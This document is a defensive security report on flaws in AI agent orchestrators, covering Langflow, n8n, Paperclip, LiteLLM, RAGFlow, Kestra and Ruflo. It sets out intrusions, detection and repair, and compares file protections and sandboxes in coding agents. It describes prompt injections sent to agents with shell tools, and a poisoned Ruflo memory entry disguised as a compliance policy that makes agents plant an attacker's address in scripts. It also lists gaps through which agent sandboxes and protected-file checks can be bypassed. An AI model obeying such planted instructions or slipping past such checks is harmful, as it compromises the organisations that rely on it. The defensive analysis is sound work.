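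CVE-2025-3248 was a flaw in a Langflow endpoint that checks whether Python code is valid. The endpoint executed submitted code during the check and didn't require a login, so anyone who could reach the server could run code on it. GCVE lists all versions before 1.3.0 as affected. The fix added a login requirement. SecurityWeek quoted Horizon3.ai, the security company whose researcher found the flaw, as saying it was "not really clear" why Langflow distinguished superusers from ordinary users, who could run code on the server anyway. Unpatched servers were still vulnerable a year later, and in April 2026 an attacker used the flaw to enter one of VulnCheck's decoys and later installed cryptocurrency-mining software.

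Langflow also lets authors publish workflows that anyone can run without an account. CVE-2026-33017 was in the endpoint that prepares these public workflows. If a visitor sent a replacement definition, the endpoint ran it, including any Python code, instead of the version stored on the server. Because public workflows are meant to run without a login, the advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-vwmf-pq79-vjvx* (2026), recommended that the endpoint stop accepting definitions from visitors. An attacker needed the identifier of a public workflow, which often appears in shared links. With automatic login on, an attacker could create a public workflow instead of finding one.

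Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) measured how quickly attackers responded to a security advisory for Langflow. The advisory appeared at 20:05 UTC on March 17, and within hours the security company set up vulnerable Langflow servers as decoys with several cloud providers. The first attack arrived at 16:04 the next day, about 20 hours after the advisory. According to Sysdig, the median time organizations take to deploy a patch is about 20 days.

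Over 48 hours, Sysdig recorded attacks from six internet addresses. Four sent identical requests within 35 minutes of one another, probably from one person using a scanning tool. The other two sent stolen data to the same server, so the six addresses may represent only two attackers. One attacker copied the Langflow server's environment variables, which typically include provider keys and database passwords, and read files containing application secrets.

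Sysdig writes that no public exploit code existed at the time and that the attackers worked from the advisory's description. But OSV's copy of the advisory, last modified 11 minutes after publication, includes a complete working demonstration. The attackers may have had very little to work out for themselves, which makes the 20 hours less surprising.

Obsidian Security's *CVE-2025-34291* describes an attack on Langflow that must go through the browser of a logged-in user. Browsers normally stop one website from using a person's login on another, but Langflow's settings disabled that protection for every website. If a logged-in user visited a malicious page, the page could obtain a fresh login token from Langflow and use it to run code on the server. Because the requests come from the victim's browser, even a server reachable only from the office network could be at risk. VulnCheck's *Langflow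 <= 1.6.9 CORS Misconfiguration to Token Hijack & RCE* lists every version up to 1.6.9 as affected. The Stack reported that attackers have used the flaw to breach Langflow servers, but did not say what they took.

CVE-2026-5027 arose because Langflow did not check the names of uploaded files. An attacker could choose a name that placed a file anywhere the server could write, including places from which the server would later run it. SecurityWeek reported that the first attackers VulnCheck saw only dropped test files, presumably to find out which servers were vulnerable. Another attacker got into a VulnCheck decoy running Langflow 1.6.9 with automatic login on, eight days after the decoy went online. The attacker installed tools over the following days and ran a program that collected credentials and sent them out in about 20 seconds.

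Sources disagree about when the fault was fixed. Tenable, which found it, tried to contact Langflow's maintainers three times, according to The Hacker News (2026), and published its findings in late March. The Hacker News still called the fault unpatched in June. The Stack gives 1.9.0 as the fixed version and says the fix took six months from Tenable's report in January, but CrowdSec's *CVE-2026-33497* (2026) dates version 1.9.0 to April 14. If CrowdSec's date is right, administrators could have installed the fix almost two months before the reports of attacks, but they had little reason to know it existed.

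### Langflow's automatic login

Langflow's automatic login was meant to let people skip creating an account. It was on by default, and while it was on, one endpoint gave a superuser token to anyone who could reach the server. According to IBM's *Security Bulletin* (2026), the token gave full administrative access for 365 days. IBM, which owns Langflow, gave this default its own CVE, CVE-2026-9103, with a score of 9.8, and fixed it in version 1.10.1, announced on July 2, 2026. The bulletin does not mention whether the update cancels tokens already issued.

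The default also undid much of the 2025 fix, which required a login to use the code-checking endpoint. On a default installation, a stranger could get a login from the server and then use the endpoint as before. NVD's *CVE-2026-9198 Detail* describes this combination as a separate fault affecting versions 1.0.0 through 1.10.0. CISA added the fault to the KEV catalog on August 4 and set a deadline of August 7. CSA Singapore's *Active exploitation of Critical Vulnerability in IBM Langflow OSS* (2026), a government alert published on August 6, also reported attacks on default installations.

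Some administrators had turned off Langflow's automatic login, but this did not always secure the server. While the setting is on, Langflow creates a superuser account with a publicly known name and password. Turning it off should remove the account, but Horizon3.ai's *Hardcoded Langflow Default Superuser Vulnerability* reports that version 1.10.1 and earlier kept the account if anyone had logged in through it, which happens in normal use. The administrator would see a login page and reasonably conclude that the server was closed, even though the published password still worked.

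The public workflow endpoint also needed another fix. Langflow had added a check that rejected public workflows containing components known to run code. According to Rapid7's entry for CVE-2026-13448, the check missed several types of agent that also run code, so strangers could again use the endpoint to run commands on versions up to 1.10.1. n8n's formula filter had failed similarly, because it allowed anything its developers had not listed.

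Attacks continued after the July update. *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (Arghire, 2026) reported on September 1 that attackers were using CVE-2026-0768, another flaw that lets strangers run Python code and one that was not among VulnCheck's earlier 12. According to Aviatrix, the attackers took OpenAI keys, Amazon cloud secrets and administrators' login tokens, and VulnCheck detected more than 360 attempts. In mid-October, eSecurity Planet's *Critical Langflow Flaw Under Attack* (2026) reported another round of attempts.

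On October 28, IBM disclosed two more faults that attackers can exploit without an account, both with severity scores of 9.8. One lets them bypass security checks and the other lets them run code. KIberblick's *Langflow* (2026), a German report on the bulletin, lists versions 1.0.0 through 1.12.8 as affected. Only version 1.13.0 fixes the faults, and IBM offers no workaround. An administrator who last updated in July would therefore be exposed again.

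Langflow's developers have fixed the individual faults, but a server whose main function is to execute code has many endpoints where one missing check is enough to let outsiders run their own. A firewall or a separate login in front of the whole server blocks outsiders from all of these endpoints, including those with undiscovered faults. It doesn't help against attacks through a logged-in user's browser, and it rules out public workflows.

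### How reading a file can lead to administrator access

A flaw that only lets attackers read files can still help them log in to an orchestrator, because a file can contain what they need to do so. CVE-2026-33497 let anyone download files from a Langflow server through the endpoint for profile pictures, including the key Langflow uses to sign login tokens. Anyone with that key can create their own tokens. CrowdSec saw 275 IP addresses try to exploit the flaw between August 19 and 31, 2026. It advises administrators to replace the key after updating, because a stolen key still works after the update.

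Exploiting the most severe n8n fault, CVE-2026-21858, which has the maximum score of 10.0, also starts with reading files. n8n's editing screen had a login, but the fault was in how n8n processed its public forms. Rapid7's *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026) reports that the risk applies only to custom forms that accept file uploads without checking the content type, the label for the data's format. A visitor could send data under a different label and overwrite n8n's internal record of the upload. n8n would then treat a file already on the server as the visitor's upload.

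At the support company, a returns form might have been vulnerable if it asked for a photo of the damaged parcel, but not if it asked only for a name and an order number.

Attias (2026) showed in *Ni8mare* that this could end in full administrative control. If n8n's user accounts and the secret it uses to sign logins are in files on the same server, someone who reads both can forge an administrator's login, then edit workflows and use the stored credentials. n8n's advisory, reproduced in GitLab's *CVE-2026-21858* (2026), describes the result more cautiously, as access to files, which "may enable further compromise" depending on how the company has set up n8n and what its workflows do. An n8n installation that keeps its user accounts on a separate database server, for example, would be harder to take over this way.

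MITRE lists the affected versions as 1.65.0 up to, but not including, 1.121.0. n8n released the fixed version on November 18, 2025, and published the advisory on January 7, 2026, so customers who update routinely had seven weeks to install the fix before attackers could read about the fault.

Attias, of the security company Cyera, estimated that the fault affected 100,000 servers worldwide. That is an estimate of how widely companies run n8n themselves. The number of exploitable servers must have been smaller, because each had to run an affected version and have a vulnerable form that strangers could reach. Nobody appears to have counted such servers. The 100 million downloads that Techzine mentions are an even less reliable guide, since one company can download the software many times.

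### Paperclip and Orkes Conductor

Paperclip is an open-source orchestrator for teams of AI agents that run a business. Oasis Security disclosed three vulnerabilities in it on August 4, 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Paperclip AI Flaws Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Commands* reports that two were critical. An attacker's options depended on which of two modes Paperclip was running in.

In Paperclip's "authenticated" mode, people log in over a network, but by default anyone could register an account. Creating a company, Paperclip's term for a group of agents, required administrator rights. However, Forkast explains that users could also import a company from a file, and that this endpoint lacked the administrator check. The imported file could contain agent configurations, which an attacker could use to run commands on the server. This fault, CVE-2026-41679, has a score of 10.0. If registration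 had been closed, only existing users could have exploited the missing check.

Desktop installations of Paperclip run in "local_trusted" mode by default. GCVE records that this mode gives every request full administrator rights without a login, on the assumption that only the owner's computer can send one. Because of a flaw with a severity score of 9.6, a malicious web page visited by the owner could make the browser treat Paperclip as part of the attacker's site and pass the attacker's requests to it. As with Langflow's CVE-2025-34291, an attack could succeed even if the program was not exposed to the internet.

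The third fault, with a score of 8.3, exposed information about agents and the installation through endpoints that lacked proper permission checks. According to Field Effect, Paperclip fixed all three faults in version 2026.416.0 on April 16, well before Oasis Security published them. Metasploit, a widely used attack-testing toolkit, now includes a module for the first fault, so exploiting an old version takes little skill. Oasis Security's *Breaking the Paperclip* advises users to update and to review their deployment mode and registration settings.

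Orkes Conductor is an older workflow engine that companies now also use to run AI agents. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-58138* (2026) describes a fault that let strangers submit workflow definitions containing JavaScript or Python expressions. Conductor evaluated the expressions without a sandbox, so they could run commands on the server. The fault affects versions from 3.21.21 up to, but not including, 3.30.2, and has a CVSS score of 9.3 or 9.8, depending on the version of the scale.

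Empirical Security's *September 2026 CVE of the Month* (2026) notes that Conductor's open-source version still ships without authentication. Paperclip's update closed a gap in its existing login. Conductor's update deals with dangerous expressions but does not add a login, so a stranger who can reach an updated server may still be able to submit ordinary workflows, which could use any systems the company has connected. A vulnerability scanner would report the updated server as fixed. IBM, by contrast, treated Langflow's automatic login as a vulnerability in itself, so scanners can warn about it.

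### How many servers strangers can reach

Internet scans give a rough idea of exposure. In 2025, when attackers were exploiting CVE-2025-3248, the scanning company Censys found about 460 Langflow servers that anyone could reach. A year later, SecurityWeek reported about 7,000 in its coverage of CVE-2026-5027, most of them in North America. The increase probably reflects Langflow's growing popularity, but the two counts may have used different methods, so they can't be used to calculate a reliable growth rate.

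Neither figure shows how many servers were vulnerable. Reiter and colleagues report "hundreds" of Langflow servers that were both reachable and vulnerable, a small share of 7,000. They don't explain how they tested for vulnerability or which faults they included.

Wiz's 2026 survey of its customers' cloud systems found that at least 57% of organizations had installed AI agent tools that they run themselves (SiliconANGLE, 2026). At least 80% of cloud environments contained an MCP server, but only 5% had one open to the internet. The survey covers only cloud environments, so it would miss an agent builder running on an office computer or in an employee's personal account.

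### Attacks on decoy servers

VulnCheck used real, vulnerable copies of Langflow as decoy servers, or honeypots. A honeypot has no legitimate users, so almost anything that reaches it is a scan or an attack. Reiter and colleagues counted more than 15,000 successful attempts on these decoys using three faults: CVE-2025-3248, CVE-2026-5027 and CVE-2026-0769. One automated attacker can make thousands of attempts, so the count gives little indication of how many attackers there were or how many real companies were affected.

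Wiz ran decoys of LiteLLM, Langflow, Flowise, the database ChromaDB, Ollama and other AI products for 90 days. It reports sustained attacks, with tools adapted to particular products, but gives neither the dates nor a total. On the LiteLLM decoys, attackers submitted false MCP server entries to a function that tests an entry before saving it, and LiteLLM ran the commands in those entries. An attacker could therefore run a program through the configuration interface without changing the saved configuration.

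Results from decoys show what is likely to happen to an unpatched server on the open internet, but not how often companies leave servers in that state. The companies that publish these results also sell protection against the attacks. The evidence is fairly new, and Zenity's *Proof Over Prediction*, which describes another worldwide set of decoys, notes that few honeypots have imitated AI systems.

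Some attackers in Wiz's study sent prompt injections to agents instead of using the management interface. They targeted agents built with LangChain, Flowise and two other products, hoping that one with a shell tool would run a command. The command contacted the attacker's server, confirming that it had run even though the agent's reply revealed nothing. Where this worked, the attackers then installed mining software. Wiz did not capture the wording of the injections but inferred it from the commands that followed. A login on the management interface would not have stopped these attackers if the agent also accepted messages from the public.

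## What attackers do with a compromised orchestrator, and how it is undone

Decoy servers hold little worth stealing, so they only partly show what attackers do after a successful attack. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes what attackers did in three intrusions that Microsoft investigated on real installations of LiteLLM, RAGFlow and Kestra at unnamed organizations. These cases cannot establish how common such attacks are, because there are only three and Microsoft, which sells security monitoring, chose them.

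### LiteLLM: stolen keys, a copied database and mining

A LiteLLM gateway can hold its database login and a master key for administering the gateway, as well as the providers' keys and its own virtual keys.

Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers probably got in through the gateway's exposed interface. It considers the evidence consistent with the combined use of two vulnerabilities but does not confirm that the attackers used them. The first, CVE-2026-42271, was in the MCP server test function that attackers also used against Wiz's decoys. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM vulnerability under active attack, CISA warns (CVE-2026-42271)* explains that anyone with a valid gateway key, even one with few privileges, could run commands through this function. The second, CVE-2026-48710, was in Starlette, a web framework that LiteLLM uses. The security company Horizon3.ai found that exploiting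 it as well could let someone without a key run commands.

LiteLLM 1.83.7 fixes the first fault by letting only administrators test entries, and also updates Starlette. CISA added CVE-2026-42271 to the KEV catalog on June 8, 2026, and gave federal agencies until June 22 to deal with it. Honeypot data in GCVE (2026) still included exploitation attempts on November 7, although the daily average over the previous 30 days was less than half the 90-day average.

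The attackers' first program read the gateway's environment variables, picked out values that looked like keys or passwords, and sent them to an outside server. If one way of sending them failed, the program tried two others. The values included the address and login of the gateway's database, which ran as a separate service in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Another program used this login, so it didn't need to exploit a flaw in the database. It copied the table of model settings, which could include provider keys, and the table of virtual keys.

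They also installed cryptocurrency-mining software, changed a processor setting to make the software run faster, and deleted scheduled tasks belonging to other miners. To keep their access, they added their own SSH key, a credential for logging in remotely, to a service account. They created scheduled tasks and gave their programs the names of ordinary system services. They also marked some folders as immutable, so an administrator could not delete the contents without first removing the mark.

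The clearest early evidence was that the gateway process had started shells and Python programs. A gateway mostly forwards requests, so it has little reason to start either. Other evidence included the attackers' SSH key and scheduled tasks, and regular connections to unfamiliar addresses.

The attackers searched for rival miners, which suggests that they expected other intruders on the server. A team that finds one set of hostile files should not assume it is the only one. eSecurity Planet's *Wiz Finds Active LiteLLM and MCP Attacks Targeting AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that Wiz's decoys attracted a similar mix of credential theft and mining, so this intrusion was probably not unusual.

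### RAGFlow: a change that captured new keys

RAGFlow prepares an organization's documents so that a language model can use them to answer questions. It also stores the model settings and provider keys that its users enter.

Microsoft again has high confidence that the exposed application was the likely way in, but only low confidence about which vulnerability, if any, let the attackers run code. It lists four candidates:

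- CVE-2026-45312 and CVE-2026-28797 let logged-in users run code through text templates.
- CVE-2026-24770 let attackers overwrite files through a component that reads documents.
- CVE-2025-68700 let code escape from a sandbox.

A fifth vulnerability, CVE-2025-69286, might have helped the attackers get an account. Microsoft could not distinguish between these vulnerabilities in its monitoring because the relevant code all runs in the same server process.

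The attackers first made RAGFlow fetch a web address they had supplied, apparently to test whether the server would make requests for them. They did not run code until several days later, so a company that noticed the odd request could have taken the server off the internet in the meantime. An alert for unexpected shells would not have caught the request, because RAGFlow made it without starting another program.

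The attackers then added a hidden file and changed one of RAGFlow's startup files to load it. Whenever someone saved settings for a model provider, the hidden code sent the attackers the provider's name, the model, the server address and the key. It suppressed its own errors, so users could save their settings normally even if the theft failed.

The evidence was the hidden file, the altered startup file, a marker file recording that the installation was complete, and outgoing connections from the server. The attackers also added an SSH key inside RAGFlow's container, an isolated environment that holds a program and the files it needs. Microsoft concluded that all three intrusions aimed to steal credentials, keep access and profit from computing power, but this only partly fits the RAGFlow intrusion, where it found no mining software.

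The hidden code captured only the keys that users entered after the attackers installed it. As with the redirected model requests in n8n, an administrator who replaced the provider's key but left the startup file unchanged would have given the attackers the new key too.

### Kestra: secrets from neighbouring containers

Kestra runs workflows that can start programs and call other systems. Its workers, the processes that carry out the tasks, run the shell commands in a workflow.

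In its detailed account, Microsoft says with high confidence that the attackers probably used CVE-2026-49869, a critical vulnerability that lets outsiders bypass Kestra's login. In its summary of the same case, Microsoft mentions the vulnerability only as relevant context. Once past the login, the attackers needed no other vulnerability. They submitted a workflow that ran shell commands, and Kestra ran it like any other workflow.

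The workflow could reach Docker's control socket, which programs use to manage all the containers on a machine. Through it, the attackers listed the other containers and read their environment variables, which can contain cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets. These secrets belonged to other applications, and a review of the credentials stored in Kestra would have missed them, even though the socket gave Kestra access to them.

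The attackers also downloaded the mining program XMRig and renamed it to avoid detection. A later workflow fetched a script from the internet and ran it without saving it to disk. It stored the data it collected in Kestra's key-value store, which workflows use to keep small pieces of data.

An investigator who searched only for suspicious files could have missed both the script and the stored data. Other evidence was easier to find, including shells started by a Kestra worker, use of the control socket and connections to a mining pool.

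Microsoft noticed that several of the attackers' programs were unusually well organized, with explanatory comments and careful error handling. It said AI might have helped write them but drew no conclusion.

### Ruflo: altered memory that outlasts the patch

Ruflo, formerly called Claude Flow, coordinates groups of agents that work through Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Researchers at the security company Noma found that its default Docker installation accepted requests from any network address and offered 233 tools without a login, including one that ran shell commands. Ruflo blocked some dangerous commands, but only in its autopilot mode, so a request sent directly to the tool avoided the block (Antipov, 2026, *CVSS 10.0*). A company's firewall could still block outside requests. The fault, CVE-2026-59726, affects versions before 3.16.3 and has the maximum severity score of 10.0.

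*RufRoot* (Callahan, 2026) describes an eight-step automated attack that the researchers ran against a default installation of Ruflo. They took the provider keys, used them to run their own agents, copied stored conversations and installed a backdoor. They also added an entry to AgentDB, where Ruflo keeps learned patterns that influence its agents' later work. The entry was an instruction, disguised as a company compliance policy, to include an attacker's web address in every deployment script the agents wrote.

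A developer who later ran one of those scripts might connect a new system to the attacker's server without any contact with the intruder. MITRE's catalogue would class the false entry as context poisoning. The entry, like an edited prompt, works only if the agent follows it.

Noma reported the fault on June 30, 2026, and Ruflo's maintainer, Reuven Cohen, merged a fix within hours. Version 3.16.3 accepts only connections from the same computer by default, requires a token if an administrator opens it to the network, and turns off the shell tool. The update does not change what is already in AgentDB. Mote's *RufRoot Exposed the Hidden AI Agent Attack Surface* quotes a warning from Ruflo's guidance: "A patched redeploy alone does NOT undo poisoning."

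So far, only researchers are known to have exploited the fault. A CISA assessment in MITRE's *Ruflo* (2026) lists no exploitation, but it dates from July 9, almost three weeks before Noma published its detailed account. Action1's *CVE-2026-59726* also reports no verified attacks. Attacks may still have gone unnoticed, because an attacker could hide the intrusion. SecurityWeek's *Critical Ruflo Flaw Lets Attackers Spawn Rogue AI Swarms* says an attacker could clear the command history.

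### The losses compared

| Loss | LiteLLM | RAGFlow | Kestra | Ruflo (researchers' test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrets | Provider keys, master key, virtual keys, database login | Provider keys entered after the change | Secrets of other containers | Provider keys |
| Integrity of files, settings and memory | SSH key and scheduled tasks added | Startup file changed, hidden file added | Hostile workflows added | False memory entry and backdoor added |
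| Computing power | Mining | None observed | Mining | Agents run with the victim's keys |
| Downstream data | Tables in the gateway's database | None observed | Data from the host machine | Stored conversations |

Mining is the easiest of these losses to notice, because it slows the server and raises the bill, but it is usually the least serious. If a team deletes the miner and investigates no further, the attackers may still have working keys to every model provider the company uses.

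The RAGFlow intrusion had no such obvious symptom, since the server worked normally. The company might have learned of the theft only when a provider charged it for requests its staff had not made. Even then, it would have had little reason to suspect the page where staff enter keys.

Changes to Ruflo's memory could be even harder to notice, because the damage would appear in the agents' work, for example as one extra web address in an otherwise ordinary deployment script.

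### Detecting and repairing each loss

A patch replaces the faulty code that let the attackers in. It does not revoke keys, and it usually leaves stored settings and data alone so that customers can keep working after an update. The attackers' changes to those settings therefore survive too.

| What was lost | How to detect it | How to repair it | If the company only installs the patch |
|---|---|---|---|
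| Keys and passwords | Unexpected use or charges in the records of the systems that accept them | Revoke every secret the server could reach and issue new ones | The stolen secrets still work |
| Integrity of program files and accounts | Differences from a clean copy; new SSH keys or scheduled tasks | Rebuild from a clean image | Added code and logins may remain |
| Integrity of workflows and other settings | Differences from a known good copy | Restore that copy | The changed settings stay in force |
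| Integrity of agent memory | Entries that nobody can account for | Remove them, or restore or reset the whole store | False entries still influence agents |
| Computing power | High processor use; connections to mining pools | Rebuild the machine; revoke any keys used to run models | Mining may continue |
| Downstream data | Unusual queries or large exports in database logs | Change the login, check for altered records and inform those affected | The attackers still have the copies, and perhaps the login |

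No single sign proves an intrusion, since an administrator may open a shell on a gateway server for a good reason, such as maintenance. Microsoft advises giving priority to combinations of signs, such as a gateway process that starts a shell, reads secrets and then contacts an unfamiliar address. This approach would have worked well for the LiteLLM intrusion, but it would work less well for hidden code already running inside an application, as in RAGFlow, because that code can steal each new key without starting a separate program. Comparing the application's files with a clean copy is a better test in such cases.

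#### Replacing keys in the right order

The number of secrets to replace depends on what the compromised server could reach. If attackers ran commands on the support company's gateway, the company would have to replace the providers' keys, the master key, the database login and every virtual key. If it replaced only the providers' keys, the attackers could still use a stolen virtual key to send requests through the gateway at the company's expense.

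If the attackers had instead run commands on the company's workflow builder, and the builder did not isolate workflows from one another, the company would have to replace all 20 stored credentials.

The RAGFlow case also shows why the company should revoke the old keys immediately but enter new ones only on a rebuilt server whose settings someone has checked. Until then, workflows that need those keys will not run, and customers will wait for their refunds. Keeping the old keys active until the new server is ready would avoid this delay, but the attackers can then keep using them too.

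#### Rebuilding and restoring

The attackers in the LiteLLM intrusion hid programs, gave them misleading names and protected folders against deletion. An administrator who removed these items one at a time could easily miss one. Rebuilding the server from a clean image, which is a copy of the software either saved before the intrusion or obtained directly from the vendor, avoids having to find them all.

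After a Kestra compromise, rebuilding one container might not be enough, because someone who can use Docker's control socket can usually start new containers and give them access to the machine's files. It is safer to rebuild the whole machine and replace the secrets of every container that ran on it.

A clean image restores program files but usually not the database, where many orchestrators keep their workflows, credentials and model addresses. A rebuilt server connected to the old database may load the same hostile workflow or send its requests to the same wrong model address. The company has to compare those settings separately with a copy that someone reviewed before the intrusion.

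Rebuilding also destroys evidence. The hidden file in RAGFlow and the encoded data in Kestra's key-value store helped show what the attackers had done. A company that deletes the old server may never find out which keys the attackers took, so it should disconnect the server and copy its disk and logs before rebuilding.

#### Reviewing access to data

The program that copied LiteLLM's database tables ran on the gateway and used the gateway's own login. Its connection would have looked much like the gateway's normal ones, so a login log would have been little help in detecting the copying. A query log might have shown one connection reading entire tables, which the gateway may rarely do.

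Attackers could use keys copied from those tables outside the company's network, where its monitoring would not detect them. The providers' usage records are then the best evidence, and investigators should ask for them early in case the providers delete older ones.

#### Inspecting agent memory

Mote, of the security testing company Synack, argues that investigating agent memory may be harder than searching network logs. An agent may have summarized a false entry, copied it or merged it with a genuine one, so searching for the attacker's original wording may miss some traces. Even after a long review, a team may be unable to prove that it has found them all.

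Mote prefers a clean rebuild when nobody can confirm that the memory is sound, but argues that this cannot become the normal response because it means rebuilding an entire AI system each time. Restoring a backup from before the intrusion would lose less, if the company has one and knows when the intrusion began. In the longer term, Mote wants agent memory to have version histories and a way to undo changes. An investigator could then list the entries added during the intrusion instead of judging each one by its wording.

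Cleaning the memory does not correct work the agents have already done. If Ruflo's agents had written 30 deployment scripts while the false policy was in place, someone would have to check all 30, including any that developers had since copied into other projects.

### A key that LiteLLM did not revoke

In May 2026, LiteLLM accidentally published a configuration file containing the master key to an internal tool it used to run AI agents. Staff noticed and removed the file but did not revoke the key. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that, about five months later, an attacker used the key to get into the tool and took an access token that gave control of all LiteLLM's code repositories on GitHub. The attacker then released a version of LiteLLM containing malware that collected users' credentials.

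The chain from the internal tool to the repositories is an example of effective authority. The published key gave access to the repositories only indirectly, through an orchestrator that held a token for them.

The malicious version was available for about two hours, and Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. The number of affected organizations is probably lower. About four and a half hours after releasing it, the attacker was already testing which AI models could be accessed with stolen Amazon cloud credentials. A company that learned of the incident that evening and replaced its keys the next morning could have been too late.

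*Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) traces the theft to Python startup hooks, code that Python runs when it starts. As in RAGFlow, the attacker tied the theft to an automatic event, so users did not have to do anything unusual to trigger it. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) reports that the release also installed a backdoor, so replacing version 1.107.0 with a clean one would not have been a complete repair either.

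LiteLLM's staff found the exposed file in May and dealt with it, but they left the key working. Better detection would therefore not have prevented the October attack.

### What missing logs leave unknown

Microsoft could reconstruct the LiteLLM intrusion in detail because its security software had recorded the commands the attackers ran. Applications do not normally log each time a program reads their environment variables. Without a separate record of commands, the company might have found the miner but been unable to tell whether the attackers had also read the keys. In that situation, the only safe assumption is that they took every secret the server could reach.

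Missing records also make it hard to tell when an intrusion began. Suppose the support company last confirmed that its program files were clean on August 1, and on September 20 it discovers a change like the one in RAGFlow. The altered file's modification date is September 10, but someone who can change a file can often change its date too. So the company should treat every provider key that staff entered after August 1 as stolen, even though some may be safe.

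The same uncertainty affects backups. A copy of the settings from September 5 counts as known good only if someone compared it with an earlier version or can show that the attackers had not yet got in. Otherwise the company might restore the attackers' change. An older copy is more likely to be clean, but restoring it discards more of the staff's legitimate work, and without a log of changes they may struggle to remember what to redo.

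Sometimes a customer cannot obtain the necessary record, as in the Rogue Agent case, where Google's logs did not include the overwritten file. A record may also be incomplete. In the RAGFlow intrusion, Microsoft's monitoring had cut off parts of the attackers' commands, so investigators had to infer what the programs did from the order in which they ran and the files they changed.

Investigators may also be unable to identify everyone affected. If an altered agent asked customers for their passwords and the company kept no copies of the conversations, the company cannot tell which customers answered. It can fix the agent and replace its own keys, but it would have to ask every customer who might have used the altered agent to change their password.

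## Controls on who can change configuration

After an intrusion, a company may never learn everything an altered orchestrator did, so it has good reason to stop unwanted changes before they take effect. Limits on which files an agent may write can block a proposed change first, followed by an approval prompt, the platform's own permissions, and a review before the change goes live.

### Files an agent may not write

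A coding agent needs to write to the project folder, so vendors protect some of the settings files inside it. The table compares three products using their vendors' 2026 documentation: Anthropic's guide to permission modes, OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* and VS Code's security guide.

| | Claude Code | Codex | VS Code with Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected files | Its own settings, MCP server lists, and settings of Git, editors, shells and build tools | The `.git`, `.agents` and `.codex` folders | Files that match a configurable list of patterns |
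| If the agent tries to edit one | A prompt, a check by a second model or a refusal, depending on the mode | The write fails inside the sandbox | A prompt |
| What enforces this | Claude Code | The operating system | VS Code |
| Sandbox for shell commands | Optional | On by default | Optional |
| What removes the protection | The mode that skips nearly all checks | Full-access mode | Modes that approve edits automatically |

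Claude Code has the longest list of protected files, and users cannot shorten it with an "allow" rule because Claude Code checks the list before it reads such rules. GitHub introduced the VS Code prompt in September 2025 as "an additional layer of safety" (GitHub, 2025). Codex protects few folders by default, but users can add more. An example in OpenAI's *Permissions* keeps another settings folder read-only inside a writable project.

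When the agent program enforces a rule, it examines each action before carrying it out. This works well for a request to edit a named file, but less well for a shell command, which may write to the same file through a script without naming the file. The operating system checks every attempt to write, whichever program makes it. On Linux, Codex and Claude Code can both run commands inside bubblewrap, a tool that gives a program its own view of the disk with chosen folders mounted read-only.

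According to VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions*, approving a sandboxed command lets it run but does not extend its access. The command cannot write to a read-only folder even if the user has chosen to allow everything. Running a command outside the sandbox requires a separate approval.

Sandboxes have gaps too. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, while the built-in editing tools rely on permission rules. As of May 2026, if the sandbox could not start, Claude Code showed a warning and ran commands without it, unless an administrator had configured it to refuse. The policy summary on GitHub's settings page does not confirm that the sandbox is running, according to *Configuring local sandbox settings*. Codex protects `.agents` and `.codex` only if they already exist as folders, so an agent may be able to create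 one in a project without them. The same gap caused faults in Cursor and Claude Code.

People also give up the protection for convenience. Claude Code's prompt for its settings folder includes an option to allow further edits for the rest of the session. A programmer who chooses it to fix one typo also approves any other change the agent makes to that folder in that session. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips nearly all checks, including those on protected files. That figure predates auto mode becoming the default, so the share may have fallen since.

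An explicit "deny" rule is stronger because Claude Code applies it to its own editing tools, adds it to the sandbox's restrictions and enforces it in every mode.

None of this prevents an agent from changing ordinary project files that run later, so programmers still have to read the code their agents write. Zed, which makes a code editor with its own agent, warns that an agent could alter a build script that the user then runs outside the sandbox.

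### Settings that an administrator owns

A deny rule offers little protection if the agent or a colleague can edit the file it is in. Administrators can instead put the rule in managed settings, which ordinary users cannot edit. Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings* explains that user and project settings cannot override these, although Claude Code still respects some of their values when they are stricter. Someone editing a shared project file therefore cannot override the rule, but could still add "allow" rules unless the administrator also turns on a lock for permission rules.

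Routine changes can stop managed settings from applying. Administrators can deliver these settings through Anthropic's console, through device-management software or as a file on each machine. By default, Claude Code uses the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most settings in the others. If the support company had a file of deny rules on every laptop and someone later set one unrelated option in the console, the deny rules would stop applying without a warning, though Claude Code's status screen would list the file as skipped.

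Claude Code also doesn't fetch console settings if it sends model requests to an address other than Anthropic's API, such as a company's own model gateway. A company that routes requests this way needs to use a file or a device-management profile instead.

If a managed file is not valid JSON, even because of a missing comma, Claude Code reports the error and ignores the whole file. If only one value is wrong, it keeps the rest, and for several locks it applies the strictest value. For example, if it cannot read the list of permitted MCP servers, it permits none.

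A developer with administrator rights on a laptop can edit the managed file, so Anthropic suggests redeploying it on a schedule. The settings apply only to Claude Code, not to other tools on the same laptop.

OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes Codex requirements, which users cannot override, from managed defaults, which they can change during a session. *Running Codex safely* describes how OpenAI uses a requirement to keep its own staff's Codex sessions inside the sandbox. Codex can fetch requirements from OpenAI's servers, but if the fetch fails and it has no valid stored copy, it starts without them. A requirements file on the machine avoids this problem. On Windows, that file belongs in the ProgramData folder where Cymulate's researchers planted settings, so an administrator has to restrict access to its location first.

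Companies can also manage VS Code settings through policies that device-management software installs. The editor can run Claude and Codex as well as Copilot, but those two cannot enforce the company's managed controls for Copilot. VS Code disables Claude and Codex where those controls apply, unless an administrator permits them.

Some policies also restrict less than their names suggest. If a company marks a tool as ineligible for automatic approval, Copilot users lose the option to allow everything, but a saved approval or a model acting as reviewer can still let the tool run without anyone seeing a prompt.

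### Approval tied to exact content

When a configuration change needs the user's consent, the orchestrator can store a cryptographic hash of the text the user approved. Changing even one character of the text changes the hash. Before each use, the orchestrator computes the hash of the current text and requests approval again if the two hashes differ.

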